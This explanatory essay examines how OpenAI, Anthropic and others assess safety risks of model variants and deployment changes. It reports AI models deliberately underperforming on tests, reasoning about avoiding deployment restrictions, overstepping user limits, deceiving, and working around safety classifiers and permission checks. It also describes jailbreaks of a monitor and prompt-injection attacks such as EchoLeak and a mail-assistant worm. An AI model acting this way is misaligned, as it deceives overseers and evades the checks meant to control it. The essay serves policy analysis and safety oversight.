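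This assessment was much fuller than the one for GPT-5-Codex. The High rating in biology again carried over, but OpenAI still reran four biology tests, and most of the results were similar to those of earlier models. It also reran two tests of AI research ability. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on one and slightly worse on the other, which let OpenAI rule out a High rating in that area.

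The biology results also show how product training can distort a comparison. On one test, GPT-5.2's reasoning model refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which made the general model appear less capable. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers, so a variant can't get a lower rating just by refusing more often.

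This doesn't correct for a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The lack of any visible gain in biology is therefore weaker evidence.

### Whether a general model was already at High

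When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, no general-purpose model was rated High for cyberattack capability. OpenAI never released a general reasoning model of that generation, which would have been called GPT-5.3 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyberattack capability. It came out on 5 March, a month after GPT-5.3-Codex.

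OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It therefore differs from both in more than its coding training, so its result does not establish that coding training pushed a safe general model over the threshold.

Comparing models within one generation is more informative. GPT-5.2's reasoning model attempted only 11 of the 15 simulated networks and completed seven. OpenAI gives its pass rate as 47%, which appears to count the four networks it didn't attempt as failures. Of the same 11 networks, GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight and GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten. In this small sample, moving to the next generation made more difference than tuning GPT-5.2 for code.

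The general model looks even stronger in outside tests. Irregular, a security company, tested all three models on hacking challenges, and OpenAI published the success rates.

| Kind of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in different software from the other two, so small differences don't mean much. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was "materially similar" to both earlier models. OpenAI's simulated networks may have detected an improvement that Irregular's shorter challenges did not. It is also possible that GPT-5.2 was closer to High than its rating suggested.

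The second possibility matters because one of the safeguards depended on GPT-5.2. When automated monitors detected suspicious activity in GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as "less cyber-capable". Rerouting protects much less if GPT-5.2 is nearly as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that uses an older or smaller model as a fallback should compare the two models on the same tests, under the same conditions.

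### Testing the new safeguards on older models

OpenAI had to test its new cyberattack safeguards before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready, so it used earlier models. From December 2025 to January 2026, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor that reads prompts and answers. They started with GPT-5.2's reasoning model and ended with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said a newer model could change some results, but probably not significantly.

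Carrying over monitor results is more reasonable than carrying over refusal results, because the monitor is a separate model. But a stronger model may write attacks that its predecessors couldn't, and the monitor has to recognise those too.

The tests found gaps in the safeguards even for the older models. In 1,375 of those hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that got prohibited answers to all six sample prompts. Another group submitted 279 reports of answers that the monitor should have blocked, and experts confirmed 132 of them. OpenAI decided the gaps didn't need to delay the launch, because it also had account-level enforcement and other protections.

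The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and to a model with the monitor switched on. In about ten hours, the institute wrote a universal jailbreak that needed only one message. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests. This is a good reason to repeat safeguard tests with skilled attackers close to launch, particularly since OpenAI found that the more skilled groups in its own exercise bypassed the safeguards faster.

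### The Midas Project's complaint

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own safety framework. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from misbehaving on its own, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

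OpenAI had assessed the capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and nobody disputed that a coding version needed such an assessment. The Midas Project argued that a High rating for cyberattack capability was enough to require the safeguards in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a note in the system card explaining what it had meant.

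OpenAI's interpretation is plausible as a policy, because a model that can exploit software but keeps losing track of its plans is unlikely to sabotage much research. But OpenAI published the explanation in the system card of the first model it treated as High in cyberattack, when it had an obvious interest in the narrower reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, since a company that waits for the test results can choose almost any reading.

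The evidence on autonomy was also mixed. OpenAI said it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In OpenAI's favour, GPT-5.3-Codex didn't complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and Irregular found that the model couldn't keep its reasoning coherent across stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyberattack tasks over tens of hours, with new results still appearing after 50 million tokens. The Midas Project also noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for working autonomously.

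If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI probably didn't meet the requirement. It monitored staff use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the model had acted, and OpenAI itself wrote that such monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

### Versions made for hacking

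OpenAI also makes versions for security professionals, which it trains to find and exploit software flaws and to refuse less often. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out in August 2026. OpenAI had rated its parent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cyberattack capability but below Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests on an internal benchmark of risky tasks, such as getting round a login system, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% with its guardrails on.

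OpenAI tested the new version's cyberattack capability before launch and again rated it High but not Critical. The framework all but requires this test, since a High model trained to exploit flaws clearly has a plausible chance of reaching Critical. OpenAI also limited the model to customers in the higher tier of its vetted access programme, which partly replaced the refusals OpenAI had trained out of the model.

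GPT-6 Cyber, from November, started from a parent model that was already at Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. A model that refuses less will score higher even if it has learned nothing, but the better results on tasks Astra attempted suggest that training improved the skill itself.

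Training on hacking exercises hardly helped in the gpt-oss experiment, but OpenAI evidently achieved larger gains with its 2026 methods and a stronger parent model. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

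Critical is the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, so no improvement could have changed the rating, and OpenAI could have simply reused Astra's. It still ran new capability tests and added or strengthened safeguards, including monitoring for actions that a customer hasn't authorised. It also tested whether the model would attack an out-of-scope service placed within its reach. The model did not attack in 99.93% of tests without its deployment safety instructions, or in any of the tests with them. The 0.07% failure rate is very low, but it would still mean about seven unauthorised attacks in every 10,000 such situations if the instructions were missing.

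### Smaller and cheaper versions in 2025

Developers were less consistent about smaller models, at least in what they published. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider the model a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than the older GPT-4o but less capable than o3, for which OpenAI published a system card the same week. OpenAI may well have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly, but outsiders couldn't tell how close the model was to a threshold.

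Some of Google's model cards for its smaller Gemini models, Flash and Flash-Lite, rely on a larger Gemini model's results for dangerous capabilities. This is reasonable if the larger model is at least as capable in every area that the framework tracks. It becomes risky when the larger model is older, because a new Flash model can be better at some tasks than the previous generation's largest model.

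Anthropic had a clearer rule. When it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged that the update wasn't "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so its policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran some of the tests anyway and kept Opus 4's AI Safety Level 3 protections.

Anthropic also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It found only limited risk that the model would help someone make weapons, so it released the model under the lighter Level 2 protections. If Anthropic had applied its larger models' results to Haiku instead, it would have had to apply their stricter protections too. Companies have more reason to test a variant when a good result can spare them this extra work.

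### When small models stopped falling below the thresholds

OpenAI reached a similar result with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and faster version of GPT-5.3-Codex released a week later. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran baseline tests of cyberattack and other capabilities and concluded that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching High in cyberattack or biology, although the company was treating the parent model as High in both.

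OpenAI used test results, rather than a guess, to decide whether a small model fell outside the framework's scope clause, which is more than the framework strictly requires.

OpenAI didn't publish Spark's scores, though, so the conclusion is hard to check. Spark also makes small, targeted edits by default and doesn't run tests unless a user asks, which could have lowered its score on a long attack.

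By July, OpenAI was also treating smaller models as High. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which cost less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. OpenAI treated all three as High in both cyberattack and biology, and adapted the safeguards to what each could do.

In August, OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. It kept the July versions in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were on sale at once. OpenAI rated the August versions separately, again as High in both areas, and published a new system card for them. The framework did not clearly require this for a routine update, but it was good practice. A result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is of little use unless readers know which version OpenAI tested.

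GPT-6.1 Terra, released in late October, shows even more clearly why a model shouldn't be judged by its price or purpose. OpenAI's example of work for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model also meets the Critical threshold in cyberattack. Terra is much cheaper than Astra, which got the same rating less than two months earlier, and every ChatGPT customer on a Plus, Pro, Enterprise or Edu plan could use Terra.

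OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. It also said GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra remained better for the most complex coding work, and Terra solved only about half the tasks on a hard coding benchmark. A product manager could easily have taken those facts as evidence that Terra was too weak to be dangerous.

The table compares what developers tested again with what they kept from an earlier model. The "Rating" column gives the cyberattack rating for OpenAI's models and the safety level for Anthropic's.

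| Release | Made from | Tested or rated again | Kept from an earlier model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | Cyberattack, refusals | Biology rating and safeguards | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Dangerous capabilities, voluntarily | Level 3 protections | Level 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 generation | Cyberattack, biology, AI research | Biology rating and some safeguard tests | Treated as High |
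| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | GPT-5.3-Codex | Baseline tests, including cyberattack | Safety training | Below High |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattack | No cyberattack result | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August | July versions | Cyberattack, biology, AI research | Safeguards | High |

OpenAI has mostly tested its programming models further than its framework clearly requires. It has published the scores much less consistently, so outsiders have difficulty telling whether a variant was far below a threshold or just under it.

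### GPT-6.1 Sol and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that in internal tests the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits users set. It could carry on with a task or use outside tools without permission, and OpenAI also found problems with deception. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said came close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the price.

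The evidence suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol was developed from GPT-6 Sol and isn't a cheaper copy of the model OpenAI had just shelved. Digital Trends describes it as an upgraded version of GPT-6 Sol, and the performance comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. A shared version number doesn't show that two models have the same weights, though they may still be connected, since a developer can train one model on another's outputs without reflecting this in the name.

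If OpenAI had used the shelved model in Sol's training, the main concern would be that Sol had picked up that model's habit of overstepping limits. The published behaviour tests give some reassurance. The Astra figures here appear to be for the released GPT-6 version.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a stress test of safe computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
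| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Sol improved on its predecessor in both tests, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at keeping to its limits. Whatever Sol's training involved, it doesn't seem to have passed on the problem that stopped Astra's release. But Sol still tried to get round a warning almost a quarter of the time and did worse than Astra, the larger model, on both tests. Relying on Astra's safety results would therefore have made Sol look safer than it was, so OpenAI was right to test Sol separately.

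These tests measure how a model behaves, not how dangerous its abilities are, so they don't establish whether Sol meets the Critical threshold. GPT-6.1 Terra, which is at Critical, provides some indirect evidence. It costs half as much as Sol, and OpenAI told Help Net Security that it is weaker than Sol at the hardest coding tasks. It would be surprising if Sol were well below Terra in cyberattack ability, although Terra beats Sol on one set of scientific coding tasks. This comparison is a good reason to treat Sol as Critical until tests show otherwise, but it can't replace a capability assessment of Sol.

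Sol's price also affects the risk. On that scientific benchmark, Sol costs $5.47 per task and Astra $23.80, so a fixed budget buys about four attempts with Sol for each one with Astra. If the same ratio held for an attack that succeeded 10% of the time with Astra and 5% with Sol, four independent attempts with Sol would have about an 18.5% chance of at least one success. An attacker who could tolerate a few failures would therefore do better with the weaker model. OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do and don't specify a cost. An assessment that gives the parent and the cheaper variant the same number of attempts would miss this difference, so a developer should also compare them at equal cost.

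## Search, office-suite and on-device versions

GPT-6.1 Sol and the Codex models had new weights, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to test them. But a product team can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, for instance by connecting it to the web, letting it send email or putting it on a phone.

An existing model comes under OpenAI's framework again after a "significant change in the deployment conditions" if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI doesn't define "significant", but the contents of the two reports roughly indicate when each would go out of date.

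A Capabilities Report goes out of date when a product has stronger tools than the testers used. For example, tests run only in a chat window are poor evidence about a product that can take actions. Some of OpenAI's thresholds already take tools into account. OpenAI describes Astra's Critical rating in cyberattack by what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

A Safeguards Report goes out of date more easily, because it lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm. A chat application can't run a script on a hospital's network, so its report may not mention that danger. OpenAI's framework also lists the kinds of claims about safeguards that a report can include, and some of those claims are much weaker in one product than in another.

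| Claim | Search | Office suite | On a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Test again with web pages in the prompt | Test again with mail and long documents | The owner may be able to train the refusals out |
| Monitoring catches misuse | Possible, but at enormous volume | Possible, unless customers restrict who reads their data | Very limited when the device is offline |
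| Only trusted people have access | No, if anyone can search | Partly, through employers' accounts | No, once the device is on sale |
| The model lacks the permissions to do harm | Strong if it only reads pages | Weak if it sends mail and runs code | Depends on the operating system |

A company can check new weights and new tools separately and still miss a danger that comes from combining them. Suppose it treats a cyberattack score of 50 as a warning and gets these invented results:

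| | January tools | June tools |
|---|---|---|
| January weights | 40 | 46 |
| June weights | 43 | 55 |

The tools alone add 6 points and the training alone adds 3, so a company that added the two effects together would expect the product to score 49. It scores 55, perhaps because the training taught the model to use the new tools well. The company therefore has to test the tools and training in the combination it intends to ship.

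### Similar rules elsewhere

OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law has a comparable rule for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will redo its risk assessment and update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. The framework gives the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" as one possible cause.

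The same framework also has a check every six months, but OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. An office integration that doesn't change the model's weights therefore wouldn't normally lead to an update. It would get a new assessment only if somebody noticed that the integration itself had increased the risk.

It would help that OpenAI also requires a written explanation when it accepts a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would stop applying. If the January document for the invented flagship stated that the model couldn't read private mail, the office group would know in April that its plan broke an assumption. Finding this out in April seems more useful than arguing in June about whether a change is significant.

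Anthropic instead builds deployment into its threshold for misaligned systems, which a model can approach through heavier reliance and wider access alone.

### One model with two levels of protection

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two releases with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards to block dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas, and only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic can access it directly.

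Mythos and Fable are the clearest published example of two deployments that differ in risk but not in underlying capability. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk tests on Mythos and used the results for both, which is sound because Fable's extra filters can't make it more capable than Mythos. A company with several products built on the same weights could likewise test capability once, with the fewest restrictions and the best tools, and then test the safeguards in each product.

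Even Mythos refused enough questions to distort some of the biology tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. That version also refused occasionally. A company that measures capability with its least restricted product should therefore check that the product isn't refusing test questions.

The safeguards depend on the product, so they need separate tests. Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but the standing instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved its handling of such requests. A product group that used the same weights with its own instructions, about formatting spreadsheets for example, would lose that improvement unless it also copied the safety instructions.

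Anthropic released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. It measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because both use the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the weights, but less so for behaviour that depends on what the model can access, such as misusing a customer's files, which can't happen in a test that contains no files.

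Claude Security scans a customer's code for security flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It doesn't fit neatly into the division between public and vetted versions. It runs on Mythos 5.1, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, so its narrow purpose has to provide some of the protection that vetting provides elsewhere. The extra risk is probably small, since Fable already lets anyone look for flaws in source code. The risk would grow if customers found a way to give the product other instructions.

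### ChatGPT agent and search products

In July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read connected accounts such as a user's mail. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

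OpenAI had trained a new model for ChatGPT agent, so the High rating doesn't prove that adding tools alone would raise an existing model to that level. But OpenAI's biology testing does cover tool use. OpenAI measures both how well a system informs somebody making a weapon and how well the system itself uses relevant tools, "such as ordering precursor materials via the Internet", which a model limited to a chat window can't do.

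OpenAI's system card for Operator, a browser-using agent from January 2025, reused the cyberattack and persuasion ratings of its parent model, GPT-4o. OpenAI ran new tests in biology and autonomy, where browser use seemed more likely to matter. This is a good way to handle a change of tools, provided the developer gives equally specific reasons for skipping some areas and testing others.

Deep research, which writes long reports from web sources, came out the following month. It used an early version of o3 tuned for browsing, and OpenAI released it about two months before o3 itself, when no assessment of the parent model had been published. OpenAI did not publish a system card for deep research until three weeks after the first paying customers got access. The card rated it Medium in all four areas OpenAI then tracked.

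OpenAI described the model behind ChatGPT's ordinary search feature, released in October 2024, as a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned partly on outputs distilled from o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low risk in biology and o1-preview Medium. The cautious choice for such a mixture is to assume the higher rating until tests show otherwise, because nobody can tell from the product's name which of the two models it resembles in a dangerous area.

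Google has used customised Gemini models in its search engine since 2024. In May 2025 it announced a custom version of Gemini 2.5 for AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and for AI Mode, a conversational version of Search. "Custom" could mean fine-tuning, distillation or only different instructions, and each would need different evidence before Google could reuse the original model's safety results. Google's model card for the later Gemini 3 Pro lists AI Mode as one place to use that model. The card assesses Gemini 3 Pro, so it is most useful for Search if the version there has the same weights.

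### What web access and a large audience add

Web access may add less to the biological risk than it seems to. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, including search engines. In its other framework, the lowest tier for weapons covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or a search engine. The next tier covers help that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet.

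By that standard, a search product adds little by finding a scientific paper, but much more if it can choose the right one, identify a missing step and explain why an experiment keeps failing. Web access could matter most for a small model that reasons well but has little stored knowledge, because it can look up what it lacks. Before arguing that a search version is too small to be dangerous, a company should test it with the search engine connected.

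Those tests are hard to interpret, because a model with web access may find published solutions to the exercises. OpenAI noted this problem when it tested deep research. Blocking pages that contain solutions makes the test a fairer measure of skill but removes help that a real attacker would have, so it makes sense to run the tests with and without blocking.

Google reported in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion users a month. With an audience that large, even rare failures can happen often. If one answer in 10 million is seriously wrong, a product that gives a billion answers a day will produce about 100 such answers daily, while a product that gives 10 million will produce about one.

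But a large audience doesn't increase every risk in proportion. Someone determined to make a weapon will look for the most helpful model available, however many users it has. If a chat application already offers the same model with equally strong safeguards, putting it in a search engine adds little to what that person can do. The danger increases if the search version is easier to use anonymously or has weaker filters.

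Political manipulation depends more directly on the audience. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage policies and misuse investigations. OpenAI still covers harmful manipulation in its other framework, though it calls that part exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring is reasonable for organised campaigns, which leave traces in account behaviour. It would be less likely to catch a slight slant across millions of ordinary answers, but a company could look for that before launch.

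Capability tests for manipulation can also be hard to interpret. When asked to run influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within Anthropic's range for its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people instead of real ones.

### Office suites

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace can work with an organisation's mail, documents and calendars. According to Simon Willison, a software developer, attackers can easily steal data from an AI system that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. A search product usually takes in text from strangers but may lack the other two features, whereas an office assistant can easily have all three.

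In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In June 2025, Aim Security published such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email. When the victim later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The victim's software would then request the image, sending the data to the attacker without the victim clicking anything.

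Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Two months later, other researchers showed that a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could make Gemini operate lights and other devices in a victim's home.

A capability assessment of the model behind Copilot would probably have missed EchoLeak, because the attack depended on how the product combined incoming mail, private files and automatic image requests, not on the model knowing how to break into anything. Finding such a flaw required testing the finished product, and that fell to Microsoft because the model's developer may never have seen that combination.

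A product's name may not identify the model it runs on. Microsoft added GPT-5 to Copilot in August 2025 and began offering Anthropic's models in parts of it the following month. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their own models, so the relevant card can change while the product keeps its name. An assessment of Copilot's access to email should therefore record which model Copilot was using, and Microsoft would have reason to repeat the assessment when the model changes.

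More capable models may create other problems in an office suite. Anthropic's monitoring of staff use found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it also started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model's actions served the user's task rather than a separate goal. Even so, a rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 cases in 100 million responses, and in an office product some could involve other people's mail.

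The hypothetical office product meets all three of Willison's conditions if it can send mail as well as read it. The group could remove one condition by letting the product draft messages but not send them, or by asking the customer to approve each recipient. It would also have to block indirect routes such as web requests. These limits don't make the model less capable, but they give the company a much better argument that its safeguards are sufficient.

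### Severe risks and ordinary product harms

Most data leaks fall outside the safety frameworks, even when they are serious for the customer. For example, an office assistant leaking a firm's contracts meets two of OpenAI's five criteria for a closely tracked risk, because the danger is plausible and a company can measure how often an attack works. It may meet a third, because the harm may be impossible to undo. But it fails the severity test, because the harm is far below thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It also fails the novelty test, because criminals could steal contracts before AI assistants existed.

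Developers still address such harms. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level. Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, and reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark. In the system card, it reports those tests separately from the ones its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires. An office product could therefore need extensive privacy and security testing without needing a new assessment under the framework.

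Assessing data leaks separately from biology risk is useful. If every data leak led to a new biology assessment, the experts would spend their time on products whose biology risk hadn't changed. Customers also couldn't use a good biology result to judge whether a product keeps information confidential.

The categories can overlap, though, when a product connects many organisations. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a worm that spread between experimental AI mail assistants. An email made one assistant copy the attacker's instructions into its replies, and the next assistant to read a reply did the same. If a similar worm spread through a widely used office suite, a single incident could cause more than a billion dollars of damage, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's legal framework. Reaching the hundreds of billions in the *Preparedness Framework* would be much harder.

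A sensible rule would be for the office group to treat a product weakness as a possible severe risk if one attack could spread between customers or let an attacker control systems that many people depend on. The group would refer such weaknesses for assessment under the framework and handle isolated leaks through its normal security process.

### Models on phones and laptops

An on-device model runs on hardware the customer controls. Codex can run commands on a customer's computer, but its weights stay on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can monitor requests and close accounts. A model whose weights are stored on a phone can run without contacting the developer. The manufacturer may hide the weights from ordinary apps, but a skilled owner may be able to copy them, remove the filters and fine-tune the model.

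Putting a model on users' devices is close to releasing its weights, which OpenAI gives as an example of a significant deployment change. It is also hard to reverse. A developer can send out a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one and use techniques invented after the developer tested it. An on-device model therefore needs a larger margin below a threshold than the same model on a server.

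Developers can reasonably argue that on-device models are too weak to need a fresh safety assessment. The first Gemini Nano models, which Google introduced in December 2023, had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. Google distilled them from larger Gemini models and stored them at 4 bits per weight, so the weights take up about 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes. Apple's on-device language model has about 3 billion weights. A model this small can't store nearly as much specialised knowledge as a flagship model, and its mistakes quickly show on long tasks.

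One of DeepSeek's distilled models supports part of this argument and weakens another. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, after training it on examples from its much larger R1. With 1.5 billion weights, it is small enough to run on a phone.

| Test | DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics competition | 28.9% | 9.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 33.8% | 49.9% |
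| Programming problems | 16.9% | 32.9% |

The small model was about three times as accurate as GPT-4o at competition mathematics, but much worse on the other two tests. Guessing would score 25% on the science questions, so the model knew very little advanced science. Distillation had passed on a narrow reasoning skill much better than broad knowledge. The biology thresholds depend heavily on knowledge and practical troubleshooting, so a model that runs on a phone is probably still far below them.

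Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not yet published the results, and the report is weak evidence about general assistants. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't exempt a model trained for one scientific task from a fresh safety assessment because of its small size alone.

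Larger computers reach high capability sooner than phones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card were about a year or less behind the frontier on benchmarks. OpenAI began treating models as High in biology that summer. If dangerous abilities follow the same lag, a well-equipped home computer might be able to run a comparable model by late 2026. However, benchmarks probably overstate how well small models do on unfamiliar work, and a phone has much less memory than such a computer. The estimate is therefore a reason to test laptop models, but it doesn't show that phone models are dangerous.

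GPT-6.1 Terra's Critical rating in cyberattack is also consistent with the argument about phones, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers and its low price doesn't mean it would fit on a phone.

Apple's use of Gemini combines several of these problems. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, and Apple has reportedly used Gemini to build its own models. Google's capability results may carry over to these models under the same conditions as for any other fine-tuned or distilled version, but Google's tests of the safeguards in its own products wouldn't show whether Apple's models refuse the same requests. Apple was not among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks METR listed.

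Apple's system can pass harder requests from the small on-device model to a larger model on Apple's servers, so an assessment of the small model alone would cover only part of the product. A fair test would include the larger model and any web search the assistant can use.

A developer could run the automated dangerous-capability tests on the small model itself once per generation, using a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing. This is a modest amount of work, given that the weights may stay on millions of phones for years.

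## Who decides, and whether a product group has to ask

A developer can apply its framework to a variant only if somebody who knows the framework learns that the variant exists. In the invented example, the office group copied the flagship in April for a June launch. The laboratory's testers could have heard about it in April, in the last week of May, or from a customer after the launch. The published frameworks are fairly detailed about who decides a case once somebody raises it, but much less detailed about who has to raise it.

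### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Its most important power over variants is to decide whether the framework covers them when that is unclear, because a variant it excludes doesn't have to go through any of the later steps.

The group has less power over releases. It can recommend against a release, but only OpenAI's leadership or board can stop one. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI also states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster".

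The framework requires a Capabilities Report for every covered model, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for telling the group about a variant that might be covered. A product manager who is sure an update is too small to count would see no reason to refer it as a doubtful case. The group may then see only the variants that someone else already found worrying.

OpenAI's employees can partly make up for this. Any of them can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation. If an engineer in the office group asked for that summary and nobody could produce one, they would have good reason to ask why.

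Relying on staff to raise concerns works only if they feel safe doing so. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the dismissed researchers said their firing would make other safety staff afraid to speak up. Even if OpenAI was right about these researchers, their colleagues may now be more cautious, so the company shouldn't depend on staff coming forward to find out about its own products.

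OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. The rules therefore apply to product groups inside either company as well as to the research laboratory. But OpenAI doesn't assign any team in either company the job of reporting a variant.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

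Anthropic gives more of the authority to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy and approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The officer can therefore decide that a variant needs its own analysis and withhold approval until it gets one. However, the policy doesn't define "relevant", so a product group could decide that its fine-tuned version doesn't need the officer's approval and not ask for it.

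The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and any deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway.

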